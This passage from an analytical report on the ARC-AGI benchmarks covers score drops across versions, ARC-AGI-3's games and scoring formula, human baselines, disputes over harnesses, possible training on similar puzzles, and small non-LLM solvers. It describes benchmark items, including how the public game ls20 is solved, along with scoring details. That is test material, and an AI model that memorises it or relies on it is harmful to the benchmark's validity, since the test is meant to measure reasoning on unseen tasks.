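| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 3% |

The drop in scores on the second version varied widely in the survey, from 12% for Deep Think (a factor of 1.1) to 87% for a hierarchical neural network by Wang and colleagues, which fell from 40.3% to 5% (a factor of eight). The survey acknowledges in its main text that the drop depends on scale, which fits the data much better than the steady two- to threefold drop claimed in its abstract.

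Weaker models still show large drops. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, tested in July 2026, scored 53.5% on the first version and 10.3% on the second. Alibaba's small Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.5% to 42.4%. The size of the drop therefore depends more on how capable a system is than on when it was built. One would expect this pattern if the second version were a harder test of much the same ability.

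Vahdati and colleagues also argue that the versions differ systematically only in the number of steps, which would isolate combining steps as the weakness. A rough calculation casts doubt on this. If each step succeeds independently, a system that scores *s* on tasks averaging 1.3 steps should score about *s* to the power of 2.7/1.3 on tasks averaging 2.7. That gives 27% for o3, which scored 3%, and 86% for Opus 4.6, which scored 68.8%. Either steps become harder when they interact, as the survey's argument implies, or the larger grids, extra objects and less familiar rules matter too. The designers changed all of these at once, so the scores can't separate their effects.

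The best argument for the survey's view is that the average tester did about equally well on both versions, while machines in 2025 did clearly worse on the second. The 76% average that Vahdati and colleagues give for people on the first version is for the easier training tasks.

They also write that leading models narrowed the gap only by spending orders of magnitude more. That is true of commercial models compared with contest entries, but Opus 4.6 and Deep Think each cost only about twice as much per task on the second version as on the first. Opus 4.6 went from $1.88 to $3.64, and Deep Think from $7.17 to $13.62. By July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* described that model's cost on both versions as negligible.

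ARC Prize's assessment from December 2025 has held up better. The organization considered closing the remaining gap in accuracy a matter of engineering, but thought closing the gap in efficiency would take new ideas. The best accuracy rose by 30 points within about two months. The announced limit was probably not fundamental, because it disappeared within a few months in systems that still appear to be language models with long chains of thought. However, the rise does not prove that the models learned to combine ideas as people do, since companies may have trained them on many similar puzzles.

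## How long did people lead on the third version, which consists of games?

People led on the ARC-AGI-3 games for roughly four to five months. When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, no AI model scored above 0.5%. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, or 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. The low AI scores at release were partly due to how ARC Prize ran the test, because at least one of the same models did far better on some public games when run with different software.

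### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. Each public game has six to ten levels, which get harder and build on what the player learned earlier.

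Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The official prompt for AI models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and otherwise explains only how to reply. The designers also left out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". The player has to find evidence by trying things, whereas the demonstration pairs in the earlier versions gave the solver all the available evidence.

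In the public game ls20, the player steers a block through a maze with four direction keys. A small symbol in the corner of the screen belongs to the block, and the exit has a symbol of its own. The block can leave only when the two match. A simplified version looks like this:

```
block's symbol      after one turn      exit's symbol
X X X               X . X               X . X
. . X               . . X               . . X
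X . X               X X X               X X X
```

One square in the maze turns the block's symbol by 90 degrees each time the block moves onto it, so here a single visit is enough.

A first-time player might press a key and see the block move and a bar get shorter, which suggests that moves are limited. Going straight to the exit achieves nothing. If the block crosses the special square, the symbol in the corner turns, and an attentive player may connect this with the symbol at the exit. A player who runs out of moves loses one of three lives. Later levels have new mazes and other ways to change the symbol. ARC Prize (2025) describes the game as transforming a symbol in various ways so that it can reach the goal.

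According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries. ARC Prize rejects levels that random play wins more than once in 10,000 tries, but it exempts first levels because they serve as tutorials. Thirteen people played ls20 in ARC Prize's tests. Six finished all seven levels, two completed five, and the other five completed at most two.

### How the score works

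The score compares the number of moves an agent makes with the number people needed when they saw the same game for the first time. Only moves in the game count, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between them. For each level and game, the basic formula is:

```
level score = (human baseline moves / agent's moves)²

              sum of (level number × level score)
game score  = -----------------------------------
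                     sum of level numbers
```

An unfinished level scores zero. The total score is the average over all games.

Suppose an agent finishes three levels of a five-level game, the first as efficiently as the human baseline and the next two with twice as many moves:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's moves | Efficiency | Squared | Weighted by level number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
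| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | not finished | – | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | – | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 2.25 and the level numbers add up to 15, so the agent scores 2.25 / 15 = 15%. Without squaring, it would have scored 23%. An agent that finished only these three levels could score at most 40%, however few moves it made.

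ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4%. But an agent has to finish each level to reach the next, so one that is stopped while still learning never reaches the later levels, which count most, even if it would have played them well.

The scoring rules changed shortly after release. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline in March was the second-best human performance out of ten, and no level could earn more than 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the current rules to 14 April. The baseline is now the median number of moves among people who finished the level. If an even number of people finished, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle values.

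If four people finish a level in 20, 30, 40 and 60 moves, for example, the baseline is now 40 instead of 30. An agent that needs 60 moves gets 44% for the level instead of 25%. ARC Prize made the change because luck could decide who was second-best. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice with no way to judge it in advance, and the wrong choice ruled out the shortest solution.

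ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level so that a player who beat the baseline on almost every level would not fall below 100% because of one weak one. The April paper's text limits a level's score to 115%, but its formula limits the efficiency to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* says an agent "can receive at most 1.15" for a level, so 115% is the current rule.

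The difference matters only for agents that beat people on some levels and trail them on others. Suppose an agent plays the first four of five levels much faster than the baseline. It can still get 100% for the game with an efficiency on the last level of about 0.84 under the 115% limit, or 0.60 under the paper's formula. A score of 100% therefore does not require matching the human baseline on every level, although ARC Prize has described it that way.

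### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize (2026) launched the benchmark with the words "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure is the share of games that at least two people on the panel finished, while the AI figure is a score for efficiency.

The human figure comes from tests in San Francisco, on much the same terms as those for ARC-AGI-2. Participants attended 90-minute sessions and received a fixed fee plus $5 for each success. They had not seen the games before and had one attempt at each. According to the paper, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. It sent the other games back to their designers for revision.

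ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants and calls the study the largest formal one of human performance on ARC-AGI, but LeGris and colleagues had already tested more people, 1,729, on the first version.

The same page lists the results for the public games:

| Game | People who played | People who finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r11l (easiest) | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
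| ls20 | 13 | 6 |
| su15 | 13 | 3 |
| bp35 (hardest) | 14 | 2 |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 |

People finished a game in 42% of attempts. Their ARC-AGI-3 score differs from that percentage because players also earn points for levels in games they don't finish and lose points for extra moves. OpenAI estimated from the official records of play that people scored 48% on average.

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the contrast between 100% and less than 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to produce a striking result. The complaint about the human figure is fair, because the average tester would not score anywhere near 100% under the formula used for AI. But the gap at release was still enormous. Even if people averaged only half as much on the hidden games as on the public ones, they would have scored almost 50 times as much as the best model.

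### From 0.5% to 62.7%

These are official scores on the semi-private games:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Between release and July | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Between release and July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

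The 0.50% comes from the April edition of the paper. In March, the best reported score was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A much smaller system had scored higher on a preview of the benchmark in the summer of 2025. Tufa Labs won a contest on three hidden games with a score of 12.58%. Its system used a neural network to learn which actions were likely to change the screen, and tried those first. The games differed from those in the finished benchmark, so the scores are not comparable. The runner-up also searched through possible actions, without first having to understand the game.

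ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common ways the language models failed. Sometimes they noticed what a move did but could not work out the general rule. Sometimes they mistook the game for another one they knew from training. Sometimes they finished a level without learning anything they could use on the next. In ls20, this third failure would mean reaching the first exit by luck and then ignoring the square that turns the symbol.

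It is hard to say exactly when AI passed the average tester, because ARC Prize has published human records only for the public games. The hidden games are harder for both people and machines. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If people's scores fell in the same proportion, the average tester would get about 28% on the semi-private games, and Claude Opus 5 would have matched that in July, four months after the games were released. If people's scores fell less, they kept their lead until September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is above even their estimated average on the easier public games.

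Astra did better still when ARC Prize let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, using a setup called the Provider Adapter:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard setup | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
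| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

In the run that scored 98.6%, Astra made fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could finish the games, but it found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

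People were still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid them about $13 per game attempted, not counting bonuses. With the bonus and a success rate of 42%, that comes to roughly $35 per finished public game. Astra's run, which scored 99.9%, cost $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games. The comparison is rough because the semi-private games are harder, so people would also cost more per success on them.

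### The dispute over harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what information it retains. To compare models under equal conditions, ARC Prize gave them all the same minimal harness, without tools for writing or running code. Critics replied that such a harness holds back models built to work with better software.

The dispute began before the release. ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. A team at Duke University let the model run Python code to search the record of its earlier moves, so it did not have to keep the whole record in its context. ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen.

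Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness on a variant of the game tr87 and 97.1% with the Duke harness. It scored 0% on bp35 with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that success with a harness on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. These scores do not quite support that conclusion, because tr87 was not one of the three games the harness builders had used, so the harness apparently did carry over to one new game, though not to bp35.

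The general difficulty of bp35 does not fully explain the zero either. Only two of 14 people finished it, but at least ten completed six or more of its nine levels.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists scores that developers report for their own harnesses on the public games. The Duke team reported 50.2% in an entry dated March 2026, slightly above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. If both figures are right, AI with suitable software was about level with the average tester on the public games from the start.

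By late July, three harnesses had reached 99% or more. One of them, baseline1, has the model write a Python program that imitates the game. The model checks the program against what has happened so far, then plans by trying moves in it, where they do not count towards the score. Its developer reports that all 25 games cost $400 to run, or $16 each, which is less than it costs to have a person finish a game.

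These scores are weak evidence of how well a system would play unfamiliar games, because anyone can study the public games before building a harness. To show this, ARC Prize released the "Human Intelligence Harness", which replays human moves and scores 95.3% on the leaderboard. But tools alone do not guarantee a high score. ARC Prize's adaptation of OpenClaw, an agent with memory and code tools, scored only 5.2%.

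In July, OpenAI objected to the official harness on different grounds. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

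The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold only about 42 screens. In a long game, the model would no longer have access to the moves from which it had first learned how the game worked.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material when the record gets too long. Together they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of tokens it wrote to a sixth.

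The settings improved the model's score about threefold. News reports often implied a fivefold improvement by comparing the 38.3% with the model's official score of 7.8%, which comes from the harder semi-private games. Claude Opus 5's 30.2% is also a semi-private score, so OpenAI's result does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol beat it.

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that developers had made for the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that the company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers could use. He called different settings for different companies "a potential parity issue" but considered them acceptable if the companies reported settings and costs clearly.

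This rule makes sense for a test of how models handle something new. A person playing an unfamiliar game can remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so erasing a model's reasoning after every move makes the comparison less fair. But a harness that contains strategies for these games adds its designers' understanding to the model's.

The two are harder to tell apart in practice, because the distinction depends partly on why someone built the software. The Duke team developed its harness for the benchmark, but searching old records with code is useful for many jobs besides ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize expects companies to build the best general ideas from harnesses into their models, as happened with chain of thought, so a method that counts as outside help now may later be an ordinary setting.

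ARC Prize now publishes results with both the standard harness and the companies' own settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

The settings also mattered more than reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter and no extended reasoning, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning effort in the standard harness.

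Claims about other models need similar caution. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Strands Agents' own harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. The first score comes from the semi-private games, but the second probably comes from the easier public games, the only ones outside developers can normally access. The official results also did not cover all the leading models. As Willison noted when OpenAI released Astra, Anthropic's stronger model, Claude Fable 5, did not yet have a published score.

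### How low were the scores at release?

The models that scored below 1% may still have had some success in the games, because the scoring squares efficiency and gives early levels little weight. If every game had five levels, an agent that finished only the first level of each, using about 3.7 times the baseline number of moves, would score 0.5%. An agent would get about the same score if it played the first level as well as people in one game out of 13 and completed no other levels.

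Opus 4.6's 97.1% on the tr87 variant is stronger evidence that the official test missed some of the model's ability. ARC Prize itself took the result to mean that models could perceive the screens and use the controls well enough. The model also had enough ability to finish at least one game that it failed without help, but it lacked a good way to use its earlier experience until the Duke harness supplied one.

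But better memory settings alone would probably not have closed the gap. Tripling the best score at release, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, would have raised it to only 1.5%. The effect on the older models might have been larger or smaller, since on Astra it ranged from 1.6-fold at maximum effort to 5.6-fold at low effort. The most direct check would be to run the release models with the July settings on the semi-private games, but nobody has published such a run.

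The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is better evidence of progress in the models, because ARC Prize ran them all with its own minimal harness. Some of the progress may have come from training on similar games. ARC Prize made the hidden games different from the public ones to limit this, but it cannot see what companies train on.

### Plans for a fourth version

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. After Astra's result, ARC Prize called the model a noticeable step forward but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The two statements are compatible because a system can get better at exploring unfamiliar games without being able to learn everything people can.

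The games also leave out much of what makes real problems hard. Their rules are fixed, the same move in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a definite end. ARC Prize is considering how the next generation of tests could measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better one. Its September report gave no name, format or release date for a fourth version.

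## Do high scores show the reasoning that people use?

High scores don't always show the reasoning that people use. On a set of simple puzzles in the ARC format, about 27% of the correct answers that OpenAI's o3 gave in 2025 came with a rule that was wrong or that the designers had not intended, compared with about 7% for people. Companies may also have trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, though outsiders can't check this. But there is little sign that models have memorised hidden answers, and some evidence that what they learn from practice carries over to new rules.

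### Leaked answers

A high score would mean very little if the model had already seen the test. ARC Prize complains that models have become familiar with this kind of puzzle. It does not claim that the semi-private tasks have leaked, though they could have.

ARC Prize concludes that ARC data are well represented in Gemini 3 Deep Think because the model used the corpus's colour code unprompted, writing "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid" in its reasoning. A model that knew the ten colours but matched them to digits at random would get both green and magenta right about once in 90 tries.

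Gemini 3 clearly recognised the format, but it could have learned the colour code from papers and programs about ARC rather than from the tasks themselves. ARC Prize says it can't tell how much this familiarity raises scores.

A group around Melanie Mitchell at the Santa Fe Institute tried to measure the effect. In a preliminary experiment for *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, the researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&" and gave the public evaluation tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at medium effort:

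| Tasks | Digits | Symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

The digits are supposed to be arbitrary, so the researchers take the drop as a sign that the model has overfitted to them. But unusual symbols may simply be harder for a model to read, since GPT-4's scores had also depended on how researchers wrote the cells. GPT-5.2 also kept most of its ability after the change. It still solved about 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, while people solved 47.8% of the same tasks on their first attempt.

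### Practice on millions of puzzles

A company doesn't need the hidden tasks to prepare for them. *ARC-AGI-3* outlines a loop that could produce almost unlimited practice material. With puzzles like 0ca9ddb6, the one with yellow corners and orange crosses, it might work like this:

1. A model invents a new puzzle, for example one in which green cells send out lines until they hit a wall, and writes code that draws the grids.
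2. The model being trained sees the demonstration pairs and writes several chains of thought, each ending in an answer.
3. Software compares the answers with the grid that the code produced, so nobody has to mark them.
4. The company trains the model on the chains of thought that led to correct answers, then repeats the process with the improved model.

A model trained on millions of such puzzles may have practised one so similar to a new task that it hardly has to adapt. ARC Prize believes that this has happened with both grid versions. The Gemini 3 transcript is weak evidence for such a strong claim, but the idea is plausible because OpenAI trained o3-preview on 300 public tasks, and much smaller groups had already made hundreds of thousands of artificial ones.

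Hidden test sets only partly address this, because the hidden grid puzzles resemble the public ones. ARC Prize now thinks hidden tasks have to be of a different kind from any public ones.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, showed how much practice can improve skill. They trained a small image-processing network on 1,600 new puzzles. It solved 17.6% of the test grids when given three examples of each puzzle, and 77.4% when given 24. The second score was higher than that of any of the eight reasoning models they tested, which saw three examples. The network's design had not changed, and by Chollet's definition it was no more intelligent than before, because it had needed eight times the experience.

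One can object that people also improve with practice, and that practice is a legitimate way to acquire an ability if the ability extends beyond the exercises. In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using games modelled on a video game called *The Witness*. The player draws a path across a grid and has to discover, by trial and error, the hidden rules that determine which paths count.

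They trained Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, on 22 of these games, rewarding it for each level it solved. They then tested it on 17 private games with different rules, where it solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67 before training. Its average score on four outside tests of finding rules and testing hypotheses also rose by 4.1 points. One of the clearest gains was in deciphering invented codes. An even smaller model learned nothing from the same training.

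So practice on puzzles can improve how a model handles rules that were not in its training. The improvement here was small, and the trained model still failed more than 90% of the private levels. A large company could train a model for far longer on far more games, but it is hard to tell from this experiment how much more that would help.

### The rules behind the answers

A correct grid does not reveal how the solver got it. In this made-up puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row:

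```
            input       output
Pair 1      1 4 7       4
Pair 2      8 5 2       5
Test        3 9 6       ?
```

The intended answer is 9, the middle cell. But in both pairs, the middle cell also holds the middle number, so "sort the numbers and take the second smallest" fits just as well, and that rule gives 6. If the test row were 3 6 9, both rules would give the right answer, and the score would not show which one was used. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 stated a rule much like the sorting rule on a real puzzle about centres, and its answer was correct.

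The puzzle came from ConceptARC, the collection of easy tasks on which GPT-4 had done badly in 2023. For the main part of their study, Mitchell's group gave all 480 ConceptARC test grids to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked each model for an answer and the rule in words. The models received the puzzles as digits or as images, with or without the ability to run Python. The group compared their responses with answers and rules from the people in the 2023 study, who had seen coloured grids. Only first attempts counted, for both models and people.

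| Correct grids | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

The researchers ran the models at medium effort. Claude would have scored 72.5% instead of 60.2% if they had accepted correct grids in the wrong format. People averaged 91% in the 2023 study, which allowed them three guesses.

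The researchers then sorted the rules by hand, using the designers' own rules as a guide. These are the results for correct grids, with the models working from text and able to run Python:

| Rule behind a correct grid | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The intended one | 72.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Fits the demonstrations, but unintended | 20.9% | 19.7% | 9.5% | 3.2% |
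| Wrong | 6.3% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 4.1% |
| Missing or unclear | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 18.8% |

The 27% for o3 and the 7% for people are the sums of the two middle rows. The human figure is uncertain because so many people gave no usable explanation. Leaving those people out raises the figure to 9%. If all of them had used a shortcut, it would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That seems very unlikely, but the true gap could well be less than 20 points.

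The comparison is also a little unfair to the models. People who see colours can't sort them by number, so they couldn't use shortcuts based on the digits. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* acknowledges that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits. But many of the shortcuts didn't depend on digits. Asked about the bottom shape in an overlapping stack, Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest part of its bounding box. A partly covered shape does tend to look sparse, but the rule would fail on a stack with a sparse shape on top.

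The stated rules matched the grid that the model produced in over 90% of cases, whether or not the grid was correct. But a model could have found its answer some other way and written a matching rule afterwards. The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers repeated 48 of the test grids three times, only about 55% of each model's rules fell into the same category every time.

When the puzzles were shown as images, the scores understated how well the models could reason, because the models often described the intended rule and then got the grid wrong. Counting failed attempts, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the grids but solved only 29.2%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. Much of the trouble was with seeing the images, and many errors came from misjudging the size of the grid or the position of an object.

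The study tested three models from 2025, none at its highest effort, on puzzles much simpler than ARC's, so it can't show how often the models of late 2026 take shortcuts.

### Ten test grids instead of one

More test grids per puzzle make it harder to succeed with a shortcut. The 1,600 puzzles by Mondorf and colleagues cover the same 16 concepts as ConceptARC, and each puzzle has ten test grids. Eight freely downloadable reasoning models averaged 54% on ConceptARC and 31% on the new puzzles. ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so the models may have trained on it. The new puzzles may also be harder. The answer to a counting puzzle, for example, is now coloured stripes laid over the input instead of separate bars.

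The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. The researchers take this to mean that models apply their rules inconsistently. But a model that always had the right rule and made a slip in 14% of its grids would also solve all ten in only about 22% of the puzzles, since 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.22. The 23% figure therefore does not by itself show that the rules were wrong. The puzzles also have no human score for comparison, and people make slips too.

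The researchers also recorded the numbers in Qwen3.5-27B's network just after it had read the demonstrations, and checked which puzzles produced similar patterns. Two puzzles with the same kind of operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced more similar patterns than two with different operations 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Matching the puzzles for visual appearance lowered this only to 72%.

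That is some evidence of real abstraction, since the puzzles differed in both rules and appearance. But it does not show that the model relies on these patterns when it answers. To find out, researchers would have to alter the patterns and see whether the answers change.

### Puzzles outside the corpus

If high ARC scores reflect a general ability, the same models should also improve on other puzzles. Results from Claude Opus 5 first cast doubt on this in July 2026. The model set a record on ARC-AGI-3, scoring far above its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but improved much less on the *Witness* games. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Guanghan Ning, who leads the *Witness* project, said the results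 were consistent with the model having been trained on data specific to the genre.

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result might be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader gains, but said they were much smaller than its gains on ARC-AGI-3.

The later paper by Ning and colleagues allows a closer comparison. The *Witness* scores use almost the same efficiency formula as ARC-AGI-3:

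| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | *Witness*, first 5 levels | *Witness*, all 20 levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 22.8 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 23.0 | 3.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 27.6 | 11.3 |

(The Decoder gave Opus 5 a *Witness* score of 43.4, probably from an earlier version of the test.)

The claim that progress hardly carried over depends heavily on which levels one counts. Astra scored eight times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but only 1.2 times as much on the paper's first five levels, which the paper uses for its main score. On those levels, Astra also scored slightly less than Opus 5. Over all 20 levels, however, Astra scored 3.3 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Opus 5 scored five times as much as Opus 4.8.

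The early levels introduce the rules, while the later ones mostly test planning with known rules. The newer models seem to have improved more at planning than at discovering the rules. Another of the paper's experiments supports this: on eight public games, Opus 5 scored 59.9 without help and 97.8 when the researchers told it the rules. It planned well once it knew the rules but still had trouble discovering them.

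Some high scores also come from valid methods that few people would use, such as writing a program that searches through paths. Opus 5 scored 68.1 on the private games with a harness that let it run code. Its score was 4.4 when counting only the levels for which it worked out the winning moves without code.

Evidence from older visual tests is more limited. Mitchell's group summarises several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which models that accept images did poorly on Bongard problems, the puzzles with two sets of drawings. The main cause appeared to be poor vision, as it was with ConceptARC. Models tested on simplified Raven's matrices also seemed to struggle more with seeing than with reasoning. These studies provide little evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

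### What each view can explain

ARC Prize holds that a model's reasoning is tied to its knowledge. It says models do well where their training covers the subject and where software can check the answers, whereas people can reason without such coverage. This fits the Gemini 3 transcript, the drop with symbols and the uneven progress on *Witness*. It fits less easily with Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, whose hidden games ARC Prize deliberately made unlike the public ones. The theory would be impossible to disprove if every success were taken as proof that the training had covered the subject. To test it, researchers would need to measure a model's knowledge of a subject before seeing its score.

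In 2023 Mitchell and two colleagues concluded in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* that a large gap in basic abstract reasoning remained between people and AI. By 2025 o3 had matched people's scores, and her group now argued that scores alone are a poor guide to the ability behind them. The shortcuts support this, as do the image results, where the models' drawings understated their abstract reasoning. But models could hardly score 98.5% on the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1 if they still used shortcuts as often as in 2025 and those shortcuts usually failed on new grids. Either newer models use fewer shortcuts, or the shortcuts mostly give the same answers as the intended rule on the grids that ARC Prize tests.

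Success on hidden tasks is good evidence that a model will solve more tasks of the same kind, but much weaker evidence of how it will do on a different kind. Anyone who just needs the puzzles solved can reasonably accept a rule that keeps working on hidden tasks, whatever the designers had in mind. That view easily explains the near-perfect scores, but it doesn't as easily explain why Astra and Opus 5 scored far apart on one set of hidden games and nearly the same on the early levels of another.

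## Could the puzzles have been solved earlier with the hardware of the time?

More of the puzzles could probably have been solved earlier, but only up to a point. Several small systems from 2025 and 2026 scored 20% to 45% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 without a large language model. Repeating their final runs in 2020 would have cost about $50 to $9,000 each. Computers were therefore fast enough to beat that year's winning score of 20.6%, perhaps by 15 points on hidden tasks, but no small system has come anywhere near 90%.

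| System | Weights | Learns from | Reported run | ARC-AGI-1, public | ARC-AGI-2, public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | one puzzle | 20 minutes per puzzle | 20% | 4% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million, plus puzzle labels | 960 tasks | 9 hours, $148.50 | 40.3% | 5% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million, plus puzzle labels | 960 tasks | 3 days on four H100 cards | 44.6% | 7.8% |
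| Vakde's transformer | 28 million in an earlier version | about 1,000 tasks | 1.5 hours, $0.67 | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | none | one puzzle | 30 processor-seconds per task | – | 13.33% |

### Learning from a single puzzle

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) train CompressARC from scratch on each puzzle. The method is based on the idea that the best explanation of data is the one that allows the shortest complete description.

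Giving the positions of the coloured cells in the inputs of task 0ca9ddb6, plus one rule for drawing yellow corners and orange crosses, makes a shorter description than listing every cell. The description also has to include some grid for the missing answer. Since it already contains the rule, the grid that the rule produces adds the least length.

A neural network turns a numerical code for the puzzle into all its grids, and training tries to minimise this sum:

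```
description length ≈ bits for the code + bits to correct wrong cells
```

If the network gives the correct colour a probability of 50% in every cell, correcting an 81-cell grid takes 81 bits. At 99%, it takes about 1.2 bits.

Liao and Gu designed CompressARC's network to treat rotated and recoloured puzzles alike, and gave it operations that suit grids, such as shifting everything by one cell. They also trained an ordinary image-processing network only on each puzzle's demonstration pairs, and it solved 0.75% of the evaluation tasks, about the same share as deep learning had solved in the 2020 contest. CompressARC solved 20% from the same puzzles, so its advantage came from its design, not from more data.

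### Which parts of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model mattered?

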